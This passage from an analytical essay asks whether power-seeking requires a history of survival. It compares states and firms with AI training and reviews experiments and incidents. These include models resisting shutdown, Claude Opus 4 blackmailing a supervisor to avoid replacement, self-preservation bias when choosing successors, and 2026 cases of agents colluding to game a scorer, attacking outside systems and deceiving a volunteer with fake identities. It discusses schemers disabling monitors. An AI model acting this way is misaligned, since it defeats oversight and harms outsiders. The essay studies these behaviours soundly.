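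Rendall also suggests that expansion has declined because of how elections select leaders. Citizens who fund wars with their taxes and die in them tend to prefer cautious politicians, so democracies may expand less even when expansion would benefit them. They can still compete with more aggressive rivals if they are richer. Rendall compares them to worker-owned firms, which seem to put more weight on keeping jobs than on profit but often survive for decades against conventional competitors. If this is right, conquest has declined partly because of a change in who chooses the leaders, and not simply because governments responded to a safer world.

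### What leaders wrote down

Archives can show whether a government chose expansion as a means to something else. Prussia is a good test because so much of its growth came from war. In December 1740 Frederick the Great invaded Silesia, a rich Austrian province that greatly increased Prussia's resources. A few months later he wrote to his friend Charles-Étienne Jordan that the prospect of seeing his name in the newspapers, and later in history, had seduced him. By his own account, then, he wanted the conquest partly for glory.

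Japanese records from 1941 contain reasoning much more like Mearsheimer's. After the United States cut off oil exports, Japan's leaders met in a series of conferences to estimate how long their reserves would last. They concluded that they should fight soon, before the country weakened further. They treated conquest as a means, and it led to defeat and occupation.

During a crisis over Morocco in 1911, the German general Helmuth von Moltke the Younger complained that if Germany backed down, its people could go on making money undisturbed and "develop into ninnies". Rendall, who quotes him, points out that somebody whose priority was security would not have talked this way. He thinks great powers often hold sincere beliefs about honour, religion or a national mission that make them behave as if they were maximising influence. In an example he takes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, a seventh-century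 Arab warrior would have said that he fought because God willed it.

In *How States Think* (2023), Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato argue that states usually act on calculation. They call a decision rational if it rests on a credible theory of how the world works and follows genuine deliberation. They use documents and histories to argue that ten decisions other scholars had described as irrational were in fact rational, including Germany's decision to go to war in 1914 and Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor. They accept that some other decisions, such as the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, were not rational.

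Critics have objected that this standard is too easy to meet, because a government can deliberate at length and still adopt a theory that suits what it already wanted to do. Mearsheimer set a stricter standard in 2009, when he wrote that rational states assess each strategy's chances of success, drawbacks and benefits. He and Rosato now argue that leaders usually know too little to calculate those chances. That is reasonable, but it means we learn less about how carefully leaders weighed the alternatives when a state is judged rational.

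Official papers probably also exaggerate how often leaders reasoned about security, because a minister who wants a war for prestige will often tell his colleagues that national survival requires it. Private letters like Frederick's are less likely to do this, though he may have enjoyed posing as a hero to his friend.

The book's choice of cases also limits its conclusions. Germany, Japan, France, the United States and the Soviet Union made the ten decisions, and all five were great powers. Even if Mearsheimer and Rosato judge every case correctly, they have not shown how governments reasoned in Denmark or Siam, or in the hundreds of European states that disappeared. The documents do establish that some governments deliberately chose power as a means to an end, and this kind of evidence applies most readily to trained systems, but a few famous decisions cannot show how common such choices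 are.

### Why natural selection fits states poorly

The small number of states is a problem for Waltz's comparison of them with firms in a market. The fuller list contains 363 states over almost two centuries, fewer than the number of new businesses that open in the United States on an average day. With so few cases, chance can easily look like selection. If half of all states sought power and this made no difference to their survival, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 13 among 35 violent deaths would still occur about one time in six.

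Even this calculation assumes that state deaths are independent, but they have come in waves, especially around the Franco-Prussian War and the two world wars. One German campaign plan could decide the fate of several states at once, regardless of how those states had behaved. In 1940 Germany occupied Belgium and Norway but not Switzerland or Sweden. Rendall quotes the legal scholar John Setear, who asks whether the Swiss and Swedes had really conducted their foreign policies so much better.

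States also rarely reproduce. Some founded colonies that later became independent, but Rendall considers the United States the only indisputable case of a great power's offspring becoming a great power. In Godfrey-Smith's framework, this makes states at best a marginal Darwinian population. Their policies may also change too quickly for selection to act on them. Sweden, for example, remained the same state when it moved from conquest to neutrality. Rendall replies that institutions and long-held beliefs about foreign policy give states some continuity.

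Successful practices have spread among states mainly by copying. Revolutionary France showed how nationalism could mobilise a whole population for war. Germany adopted the idea and eventually overtook France. Peter the Great westernised Russia's army after fighting the Swedes. Like firms, states can copy a practice without understanding why it works, and dozens can do so in a generation without any disappearing.

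Because states copy one another's armies, it is hard to tell whether reasoning or selection produced a particular state's army. Copying also makes the great powers weaker evidence than their number suggests, since ten states that copied the Prussian general staff are closer to one observation than to ten.

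## Whether training an AI system resembles selection

Firms and states did not evolve as animals did, but markets and wars still kept some of their practices and removed others. AI systems did not evolve that way either, but training might select among their traits in a similar way. If it does, a newly trained model already has a history of selection, and the contrast LeCun and Zador draw between evolved animals and engineered machines is less sharp than it looks. The implications for power-seeking depend on which traits training favours.

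### What each stage of training changes

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the model receives a passage of text and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The training program then calculates the model's error, usually as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually follows. If that probability was 10%, the error is about 2.30, and if it was 12%, the error is about 2.12.

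Gradient descent reduces the error. It calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this over trillions of words.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, and a person, a program or another model scores the attempt. There is often no single correct next word, so the training program adjusts the parameters to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more probable. A model can't get a score for something it never tries, so this method mostly strengthens behaviour that already occurs at least occasionally.

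Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection more than pretraining does, because successful kinds of attempts become more common, much as helpful mutations spread. Pretraining does not need trial and error, because the text supplies the right answer and the gradient gives the direction of improvement. Drexler adds that a failed organism contributes nothing to later generations, whereas even a useless intermediate state of a network contributes information that leads to a better one.

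| | Natural selection | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit selected | Organisms and the genes they carry | Parameter values in one model | Behaviours of one model, through its parameters |
| Source of variation | Mutation and recombination | None needed | Differences between the model's own attempts |
| What earns success | Leaving descendants | Predicting text accurately | Getting a high score |
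| Whether persistence counts | Yes, as a means of reproducing | No | Only where it improves the score |

Persistence can improve a model's score in a limited way. Suppose a model that operates a computer accidentally shuts down its own program halfway through a job. The attempt scores nothing, so training makes the mistake rarer. The model learns to keep running until it finishes, like Russell's coffee robot. But the score does not depend on what happens to the model afterwards, and the training program ends millions of attempts without penalising the model for stopping. Drexler similarly argues that training a system to win games does not train it to want to play often, or at all.

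Training would correspond to the teachers in Sober's classroom, because it changes the model as they change a pupil. Developers apply something like the entrance test when they train several versions of a model and release only one.

### Learning as a form of selection

Before modern AI, the psychologist B. F. Skinner made the comparison between learning and evolution central to his theory of behaviour. In *Selection by consequences*, first published in 1981, Skinner (1984) distinguishes three processes. Natural selection favours traits that help organisms survive and reproduce. Operant conditioning strengthens an individual's behaviour when good consequences follow it. Cultural evolution spreads practices that help the group. Skinner thought this kind of causation occurred only in living things "or in machines made by living things".

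He also argued that conditioning can replace natural selection as well as supplement it. A species that learns quickly has less need for innate behaviour, because its members can learn what they need within their lifetimes. If so, a system with no evolutionary past could still learn through reward behaviour that some species inherit.

In simplified cases the mathematics is identical. Biologists use the replicator equation to describe how the share of each type in a population changes:

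rate of change of *w*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ × (*r*ᵢ − *R*)

Here *w*ᵢ is the share of type *i*, *r*ᵢ is its fitness and *R* is the average fitness of the population. Types fitter than average increase their share. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the same equation for a model that mixes several policies, or rules for choosing actions, where *w*ᵢ is the weight on a policy and *r*ᵢ is the reward it earns. The derivation assumes natural gradient ascent, a method that measures the size of each training step by how much it changes the model's behaviour.

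Two other papers make the same connection in different ways. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites a 1997 theorem by Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin that links the replicator equation to a simple learning rule whose steps become very small. *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (2020) treats the equation itself as a gradient method, with average fitness as the quantity that changes.

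Under the equation, the ratio between two equally rewarded policies never changes. Suppose a model starts with a weight of 60% on doing its tasks for their own sake, 3% on doing them to gain influence, and 37% on being lazy. The two hard-working policies always earn the full reward and the lazy one earns nothing. Training eliminates the lazy policy and leaves the others at about 95% and 5%, which is still twenty to one. Under ordinary gradient ascent, the ratio shifts further toward the more common policy. In both cases, the starting weights determine which of the two motives dominates, because both policies earn the same reward.

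The behaviours of a real network share parameters rather than forming a list of separate policies, so strengthening one can alter many others. The equation is therefore a poor guide to exactly what a network will learn, but it shows why we can't infer a model's motive from high reward alone.

### Different motives, same reward

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that training might favour policies that seek influence. He reasoned that developers search through a huge number of policies and keep those that perform well. Once some of these policies understand the world, any that seek influence will also perform well, because good performance is a way to get it.

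Christiano did not claim to know how often this would happen, but he thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He worried that many different goals could lead to influence-seeking, whereas the developers' intended goal is a narrow target. He was somewhat reassured that training changes a model gradually, so the model might learn roughly the right goal before it was sophisticated enough to perform well in order to gain influence. But if its idea of the goal was still imperfect at that point, making it slightly more influence-seeking could improve its score just as much as correcting the idea.

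Christiano mentions organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth only to illustrate that things which expand their influence can come to dominate a system, and that claim doesn't depend on how common such things are. But his worry about the variety of goals depends on how likely training is to produce each one, so Thorstad's objection to counting conceivable alternatives applies to it. Christiano's argument is most persuasive on detection, because a model that seeks influence has a reason to seem nice if developers favour models that seem nice.

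In December 2025 the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, which makes this reasoning more precise. They use a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, to show how training selects "cognitive patterns", the parts of an AI's thinking that affect what it does. For example, a pattern leads the AI to write some code, the code passes its tests, and passing earns a reward. The reward causes training to strengthen the pattern, which then influences what the AI does after release. To predict which patterns will last, a forecaster looks for those that cause their own selection through the AI's actions.

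Patterns that aim at very different points in the graph can do this equally well. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or influence after release, for its own sake. A schemer has a more distant goal and treats selection as a way to get the power to achieve it. A kludge is a collection of narrower aims, such as passing tests and pleasing the user, that happened to lead to reward during training.

If each pattern does whatever training most strongly favours, all three behave the same way until release. After release, a schemer might disable the systems that monitor it, and a reward-seeker might look for new ways to get reward. A kludge would probably keep its habits, and it has no general aim that would lead it to attempt an unprecedented takeover.

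Of the three, the schemer fits the definition of instrumental reasoning most clearly, because it pursues power as a means to a distant goal. But the nearest equivalent to an animal's drive to survive is the "deployment influence seeker", a kind of fitness-seeker described in *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It aims to be selected by any means, even if it has to give up reward. Because it values influence over work after release, it need not protect any one running copy.

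Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that misbehaviour in current models, though still somewhat incoherent, increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. Its examples include downplaying problems and writing the expected answers to tests directly into a program. A model with a patchwork of narrower motivations could behave the same way, so these examples are better evidence of what training rewarded than of why the model misbehaved.

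In a follow-up post, Mallen wrote that the model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of AI motivations. A system that thinks about its aims could change them in ways that training did not directly reward. Mallen also noted that culture shaped much of human motivation, and expects something similar once AI systems can work coherently for long periods, remember more and communicate with one another.

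This seriously limits predictions from selection, because even with a complete record of a model's rewards, we could not tell what it would conclude on reflection. The model might realise that resources would help it, as Omohundro and Bostrom expect. It might also decide that its other values count against taking them, as Thorstad did about robbing a bank.

### Whether trained agents want reward

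Alexander Turner, who led the 2021 work on optimal policies, argued in 2022 that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that led to it, and that those computations need not be about reward. He concluded that it is generally a mistake to describe reinforcement learning as producing agents that try to maximise reward, as people often do.

Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at that moment concern rubbish, so the reward strengthens habits such as picking up any rubbish the robot sees. The robot may later work out that pressing the button would produce reward. But it has learned to care about rubbish, and pressing the button would train it to care about buttons instead, so it has a reason not to press it.

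Turner also argues that agents need not want reward just because training selects them for getting it. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main aim. Training that selects for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly.

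Turner has since said he finds reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins. They may also have learned from text that clever AI systems pursue reward. He still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce reward-seeking spontaneously.

*When is reward ever the optimization target?* objects that Turner's claim fails even for the training methods he had in mind, because of meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn. If the rewarded action changes from one game to the next and the agent can see its score as it plays, training favours an agent that finds out which actions raise its score in each game and takes them more often. That agent is pursuing reward, at least during the game.

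Even if Turner is right, his argument is about reward-seeking and does not address most power-seeking. His robot avoids the button to protect its present aims, which is one of the drives Omohundro predicted. The AI researcher Quintin Pope, commenting on Turner's essay, pointed out that such a system would probably seek control of the button anyway, to prevent anyone from changing its values. A robot that cares only about rubbish, and not about reward, could therefore still seek power over its trainers.

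### Evolution trains learners, not behaviour

Soares used birth control to suggest that a trained system may end up with aims that differ from its training target. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that such examples misuse evolution. Natural selection changes genes, which help set up a brain's learning process. The brain then learns on its own, and most of what it learns is lost when the person dies. Pope estimates that a brain updates twice per second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while evolution changes the population's genes once.

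Gradient descent directly changes the parameters that produce a model's behaviour. Training would resemble selection if the developer instead trained a model, deleted it, slightly altered the training code and started again.

Pope concludes that modern people are new learners with different experiences, not ancestral people who were "trained" in one environment and then "deployed" in another. On this account, people like ice cream because they have eaten it and found it rewarding, so their taste for it is no evidence that a model will abandon what it learned in training when its circumstances change.

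Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer, but their argument can be judged on its merits. They say that genes contain very little of the information in a brain, so evolution can shape motives only coarsely, whereas gradient descent can adjust every parameter of a network. They compare training to upbringing. Someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

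The title of Pope's essay refers to a predicted sudden jump in AI capabilities that would leave safety methods behind. Pope thinks humanity's own jump happened because culture allowed knowledge to outlast the people who learned it, and that AI development has no comparable bottleneck to remove. He concludes that evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI progress. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls this "quite a leap", because the same standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases.

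Pope's distinction defeats arguments that treat evolution as a single long training run. But his preferred comparison, learning within a lifetime, offers only limited reassurance about power-seeking. Children learn to want money because it leads to many other things they like. Skinner called rewards like money generalised reinforcers. A model trained on thousands of tasks might similarly learn to value computing power or access to accounts, if having more of them usually comes before success. The agent that collected keys it did not need may have learned to do so in roughly this way.

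### An agent with a fixed budget

An invented example shows how reward can favour hoarding or discourage it. An agent does jobs using computing credits from a shared account. It must draw all its credits for a job at the start, up to a limit of 100. Four in five jobs need 60 credits and the rest need 90, but the agent can't tell which are which in advance. It gets a reward of 1 for finishing a job and 0 otherwise.

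Suppose the agent sometimes draws 60 credits and sometimes hoards by drawing all 100. It finishes 80% of its jobs when it draws 60 and all of them when it hoards, with at least 10 credits left over each time. Training therefore strengthens the hoarding.

The developer might then deduct 0.01 from the reward for every unused credit. Hoarding leaves 40 credits unused on most jobs and 10 on the rest, an average of 34, so its average reward falls to 0.66. Drawing 60 credits still earns 0.80, because none are left unused, assuming the agent spends them all on the jobs it fails to finish. Hoarding would earn more only if the deduction were below about 0.006 per credit.

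The table shows the shares of both habits over 20 rounds of training, with hoarding starting at 10%. Each round multiplies a habit's share by *e* raised to the power of its reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. This is a form of the replicator equation from *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019).

| Conditions in training | Average reward for hoarding | Average reward for drawing 60 | Hoarding after 20 rounds |
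|---|---|---|---|
| Some jobs need 90 credits, no deduction | 1.00 | 0.80 | 86% |
| Some jobs need 90 credits, 0.01 deducted per unused credit | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.7% |
| Every job needs 60 credits, no deduction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10% |

The results do not show what the agent would do with an unlimited budget. An agent that learned to hoard may have learned either to draw 100 credits or to draw the maximum available. Both rules produce the same behaviour in training, but without a limit, an agent following the first would still draw 100 credits, while one following the second would take everything it could.

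Penalising the hoarding leaves a similar uncertainty. The agent may have learned to take no more than it expects to use, or it may have learned to avoid deductions. If it learned to avoid deductions, it has no reason to hold back when the unlimited account has none. Skinner wrote that behaviour produced by natural selection worked well only in conditions like those that had selected it, and the same caution applies here. A researcher has to change the payoffs and watch what the agent does to find out which rule it learned.

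The credits in the example expire when each job ends. If unused credits carried over and the agent's score covered a long series of jobs, saving them could earn reward for much the same reason that cash helps a company through a recession. Developers who train agents on longer projects may therefore create more situations in which accumulating resources raises the agent's score, even though they never reward survival.

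### What models inherit from text

A model can also learn to seek power without being rewarded for it. Much of the text in pretraining is by or about people, firms and states that passed through the filters described earlier. Drexler notes that models can reproduce the ambitions described in such text, and calls this the "mimicry channel". For example, a model that can write a convincing memo about how a chief executive might fight off a takeover can produce a similar plan when somebody asks it to help run a company.

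Pretraining text may make power-seeking look more common than it is. History books, for example, teach a model mostly about prominent companies. But pretraining also includes recipes, messages and forum posts by people with ordinary aims, so the distortion is probably greatest on subjects where most of the writing is about famous cases.

Barnett and colleagues give a reason to think this route matters. Soares and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had cited blackmail, cheating and flattery, among other behaviors, as signs of "alien drives" in AI systems. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these are distinctly human, which they find fairly reassuring because most people rarely behave so badly. But seeking power is also distinctly human, and people with ordinary ambitions have done great harm once they had enough power.

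Drexler expects developers to be able to change such patterns, and reinforcement learning can weaken a pattern that lowers the score. But pretraining helps set the weights that reinforcement learning starts from, and in the simple model above, reward did not remove a motive that performed as well as the alternatives. A pattern inherited from text could survive later training in the same way, even if it never raised the AI system's score.

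If a model learned ambition from people, its power-seeking is also weaker evidence that capable agents in general seek power. Its behavior partly reflects human behavior, which was already part of the evidence, so it is not a fully independent case.

Suppose, with invented figures, that imitating people would by itself lead 60% of models to seek power. If capability independently led half of all agents to seek power, the share among models would rise to 80%. Observing one power-seeking model would therefore favour the hypothesis that capability has this effect by a factor of only about 1.3. Suppose also that, among agents that never learned from people, only 5% would seek power for reasons other than capability. The same effect of capability would raise their share to 52.5%, so observing one power-seeking agent of this kind would favour the hypothesis by a factor of 10.5.

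A model's conduct is still direct evidence for forecasting how AI systems will behave, wherever that conduct came from. A system that copied its ambition from people may still act on it, and developers will probably keep training models on human writing. The origin does affect which remedies might work. Removing accounts of power-seeking from the training text should help if the model is imitating them, but it would help much less if the model can work out the advantages of power for itself.

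Researchers could test this by training otherwise similar models with and without such accounts. Turner suggests a comparable test for reward-seeking, checking whether it also appears in a model trained on no text about AI. Agents that learned only by playing a game, such as the key collector, already provide evidence independent of human writing, but they are far simpler than the systems people want to forecast.

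## What trained AI systems do without a history of survival

Language models are the most capable agents with no history of survival. If such a model gathers resources it does not need or resists shutdown, then power-seeking does not require that history, whatever explains it in organisms, firms and states.

That result would not show why the model acted to stay on. The model may have reasoned that staying on would help it reach a goal, or imitated people or fictional machines from its training text. It may also have thought the scenario was fiction and played along, or misread its instructions. Of these causes, a misread instruction would be the easiest for a developer to correct.

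### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In the best-known shutdown experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next request for a problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model answered later problems anyway. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

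Asking the models to comply with shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Even after the researchers told Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, it resisted in 2% of runs.

Thorstad does not find the original rates surprising, because the models had instructions to finish a task and nothing indicated that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He also notes that the experiment involved a single task and no serious harm, and that one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the problem.

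Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, testing each version 1,000 times. With no advance warning, the model accepted shutdown immediately in 7% of runs. The team counted strictly, so the other 93% included runs in which the model only tried to hand in its answers early. Warning the model that it should comply raised the figure to 84%. When the instructions stated that shutdown took priority over the maths and explained how to comply, the figure reached 100%.

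The model still complied in 100% of runs when the team told it that it would be wiped and replaced. It also complied in 100% of runs when the shutdown order came after it had submitted its answers, even without the clearer instructions. A model with a drive to survive should have resisted in both cases. The results fit a model that is trying to finish its work and is unsure which instruction takes priority. Role-play probably contributed too, because in a third of the runs where Gemini did not comply at once under the original instructions, it considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

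A model that complies with shutdown requests in all 1,000 test runs could still have a true resistance rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million requests.

Defenders of instrumental convergence can accept these results. A model that resists shutdown only while it has unfinished work behaves as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, and its obedience to a clear order may show only that the order outweighs its reasons to resist for now. But the source of the goal matters, because if each new set of instructions replaces the goal, an operator can put obedience to shutdown first every time. An aim that the model carried from one job to the next would be harder to override, and the maths experiment gives no sign of one.

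### Replacement by another model

Another 2025 experiment looks more like evidence of such an aim. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and other models access to a fictional company's emails, from which a model could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Thorstad recounts that Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In another version, Anthropic gave the models no particular goal and told them that their replacement had the same goals as they did, but most still resorted to blackmail.

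This is close to the test that Bostrom's remarks on copying suggest, since a model that cared only about its work would accept an equally good successor. Some models wrote that they could not verify the claim about the successor, which would again give them a reason to preserve themselves for the sake of their work. Others wrote that self-preservation was critical, which suggests they had picked up an attachment to survival, perhaps from fiction.

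Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that the scenario was a test. The scenario resembled a thriller, but if the model had used blackmail only because it recognised a story and was playing a role, we would expect the opposite pattern.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models 1,000 invented, routine decisions about whether to replace one AI system with another that had slightly better test scores. Each model judged every case twice, first as the system in use and then as its proposed successor. The study counted a case as self-preservation if the model chose to keep the old system in the first role but to replace it in the second.

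The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models exceeded 40%. These figures depend partly on the mix of cases, because the bias was strongest when the new system was less than two percentage points better, as it was in about half the cases. A model that showed the bias in 60% of these close cases and 20% of the others would have an overall rate of 40% on this test, but 24% on a test where only a tenth of the cases were close.

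A barrister who argued for whichever side hired her would score 100% on this measure without any wish to survive. The models may likewise have been arguing for the role they were playing. Migliarini and colleagues found that more reasoning reduced the bias. In gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, it fell from about 70% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. This counts against the idea that models work out the value of survival, since more time to think should help them do so. The result would make more sense if models followed the role when answering quickly and checked the scores when they took longer. However, a model that thinks for longer may also be more likely to notice that it is taking a test.

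Researchers at the University of California reported in 2026 that models also deceived people to keep other models from being shut down. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models might be following patterns in human data, where people protect loved ones and even strangers, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation involves a model's drive for its own survival.

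### Agents that can starve

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models into a version of Sugarscape, a simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. An agent loses energy every turn and dies when it runs out. It can collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt explained these rules but set no goal.

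In one experiment, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents next to each other with little energy and no food anywhere. GPT-4o agents attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro agents each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. When they added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, the attack rate fell to 16.7% for GPT-4o and to zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed at 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

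Masumori and Ikegami do not give the number of trials, but every percentage they report is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model. Five attacks in six trials fit a true rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. If the added sentence had made no difference to GPT-4o, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as five attacks versus one about 8% of the time.

In a larger simulation with plenty of energy, agents running on GPT-4.1-mini mostly settled down once they had enough, while those running on GPT-4o kept exploring. So some models stop gathering energy even though they behave as if they were trying to survive.

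The prompt gave the agents no goal, so survival was not a means to anything else. Before attacking, one agent wrote that it had to act "to preserve my existence", which treats survival as an end. Masumori and Ikegami think the models absorbed survival habits from human writing, which is plausible, but they did not vary the training text to check. The added sentence removed most of GPT-4o's aggression, and they interpret this as a sign that the aggression reflected a genuine survival instinct. But we would expect the same result from role-play. The prompt described death and killing and then asked for the agent's thoughts and feelings, so a survival story was a natural way to continue it.

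### Changing the training text

In January 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues reported a direct test of the imitation explanation. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI systems. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose bad actions more often in test scenarios, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

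The experiment shows that writing about AI affects how models behave, so imitation is a real cause of their behavior. But the models were small, and choosing an action in a short scenario is much easier than carrying out a long task. We cannot tell from this experiment whether a more capable model would rediscover the advantages of power after its developers had removed every description of those advantages.

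According to a second-hand report on gentic.news, in May 2026 Anthropic traced the behaviour in the blackmail experiment to internet text that portrays AI as self-preserving, and reduced the rate of blackmail to zero with further training. If this is accurate, it supports imitation, but less strongly than it may seem to, because further training can suppress a behaviour whatever caused it.

### Agents trying to pass a test

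Neither of the two most informative incidents of 2026 was designed to provoke self-preservation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the July attack on Hugging Face, gives the fullest record of agents' reasons. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

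OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began exchanging messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so they could get a passing score on tasks they could not solve. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that this was the most common reason agents gave for joining, and that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

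This is better evidence of instrumental reasoning than any of the shutdown experiments. The agents sought access to another company's computers because they mistakenly thought it would help them pass. They feared a check on how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had apparently never set one up. Their actions make sense only given that false belief, so a fixed habit is a poor explanation. Misread instructions are a poor explanation too, because the agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task.

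There is little sign that the agents wanted to survive. Some risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs, to gather information for the others. Many of these had little to lose, because the agents that recruited them looked for ones that had nearly used up their budgets. Still, an agent that valued its own continuation for its own sake would have been a poor recruit. This counts against the suggestion by Boudry's commenter that the attack was functional self-preservation.

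METR did not investigate how training produced the behaviour. Reinforcement learning may have rewarded earlier agents for tricking scorers. If so, the motive was partly a trained habit, even if each agent planned its own steps. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour.

A similar incident took place later that month at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the open internet that went beyond the test. They sent harmful files to real people. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found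 no resulting harm.

AISI says the agents did this to complete the challenge. Mistakes in the setup had led some to believe that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told them not to contact outsiders. These flaws explain part of the behaviour, but some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI has not determined whether the agents thought the scenario was fictional, so they may have been role-playing.

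### Which runs people hear about

Agents like these never had to survive, but selection still affects which of their actions get reported. Suppose researchers run 100,000 tests. If a model does something alarming in one test out of 10,000, they will have ten alarming transcripts, compared with 10,000 if it does so in one test out of ten. Newspapers might print the same five stories in either case.

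AISI reported that the overwhelming majority of its runs went as intended. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* gave the full count of these runs, but most people will have seen only its headline, which referred to "a heap of deception". Laboratory results can also be recorded as if they were accidents. OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) is an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, but it describes the University of California experiment. Its summary names two of the models but omits how often they misbehaved.

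Retellings of an experiment can omit its conditions as well as its denominator. In 2024 Harari told television audiences that GPT-4 had hired a person online to solve a visual puzzle and had lied about being visually impaired. Quanta Magazine found that researchers had told the model to hire somebody and had given it a false name and a credit card. The model did invent the excuse about its eyesight. Harari's version was almost identical to OpenAI's published account, which had already left out the researchers' instructions.

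Even a complete count gives different rates depending on which runs go into it.

| What the rate describes | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: runs with actions beyond the test, all seven models | 10 of 122 | 8% |
| The same, Anthropic's Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| The same, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 of 35 | 3% |
| The same, the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |
| METR: agents on the message board that joined the attack | about 700 of 1,200 | 58% |
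| The same, as a share of all agents launched, if there were 30,000 | about 700 of 30,000 | 2% |
| Masumori and Ikegami: trials in which GPT-4o attacked, if there were six | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| The same, all eight models, if each had six trials | 11 of 48 | 23% |

Which of these rates is appropriate depends on the purpose. Most of OpenAI's agents never joined the message board, so the 2% figure is weak evidence of what they would have done if they had. The 58% figure covers only agents that had already looked for unapproved help. AISI's ten runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

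The table also shows how much models differ. Mythos 5 accounts for nine of AISI's ten runs, and three of the eight models account for every killing in the two-agent trials. An incident involving one model is as weak a basis for generalizing about trained systems as one empire is for generalizing about states.

### Whether it only looks like self-interest

Boudry accepts that models can produce what looks like deception but denies that they deceive to serve goals of their own. Unlike the moth in his example, a deployed model has nothing at stake, because its future copies do not depend on whether it fools anybody. He compares this apparent deception to a model's declaration of undying love, which shows only the appearance of romantic feelings.

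In an interview with Quanta Magazine, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo traces concern for survival to self-maintenance, as Heylighen does. He says a machine that had to maintain itself would put its own existence before its users' requests. The agents that ended their own runs to help others cheat did not put their own existence first, which supports his view that today's systems lack a survival instinct.

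Boudry and Di Paolo may both be right about what models lack, but their point is partly about what words mean. If deception requires a stake in reproduction, no model's behaviour could count as deception, however much it resembled fraud. That definition would not change the risk to the volunteer whom AISI's agent tried to mislead.

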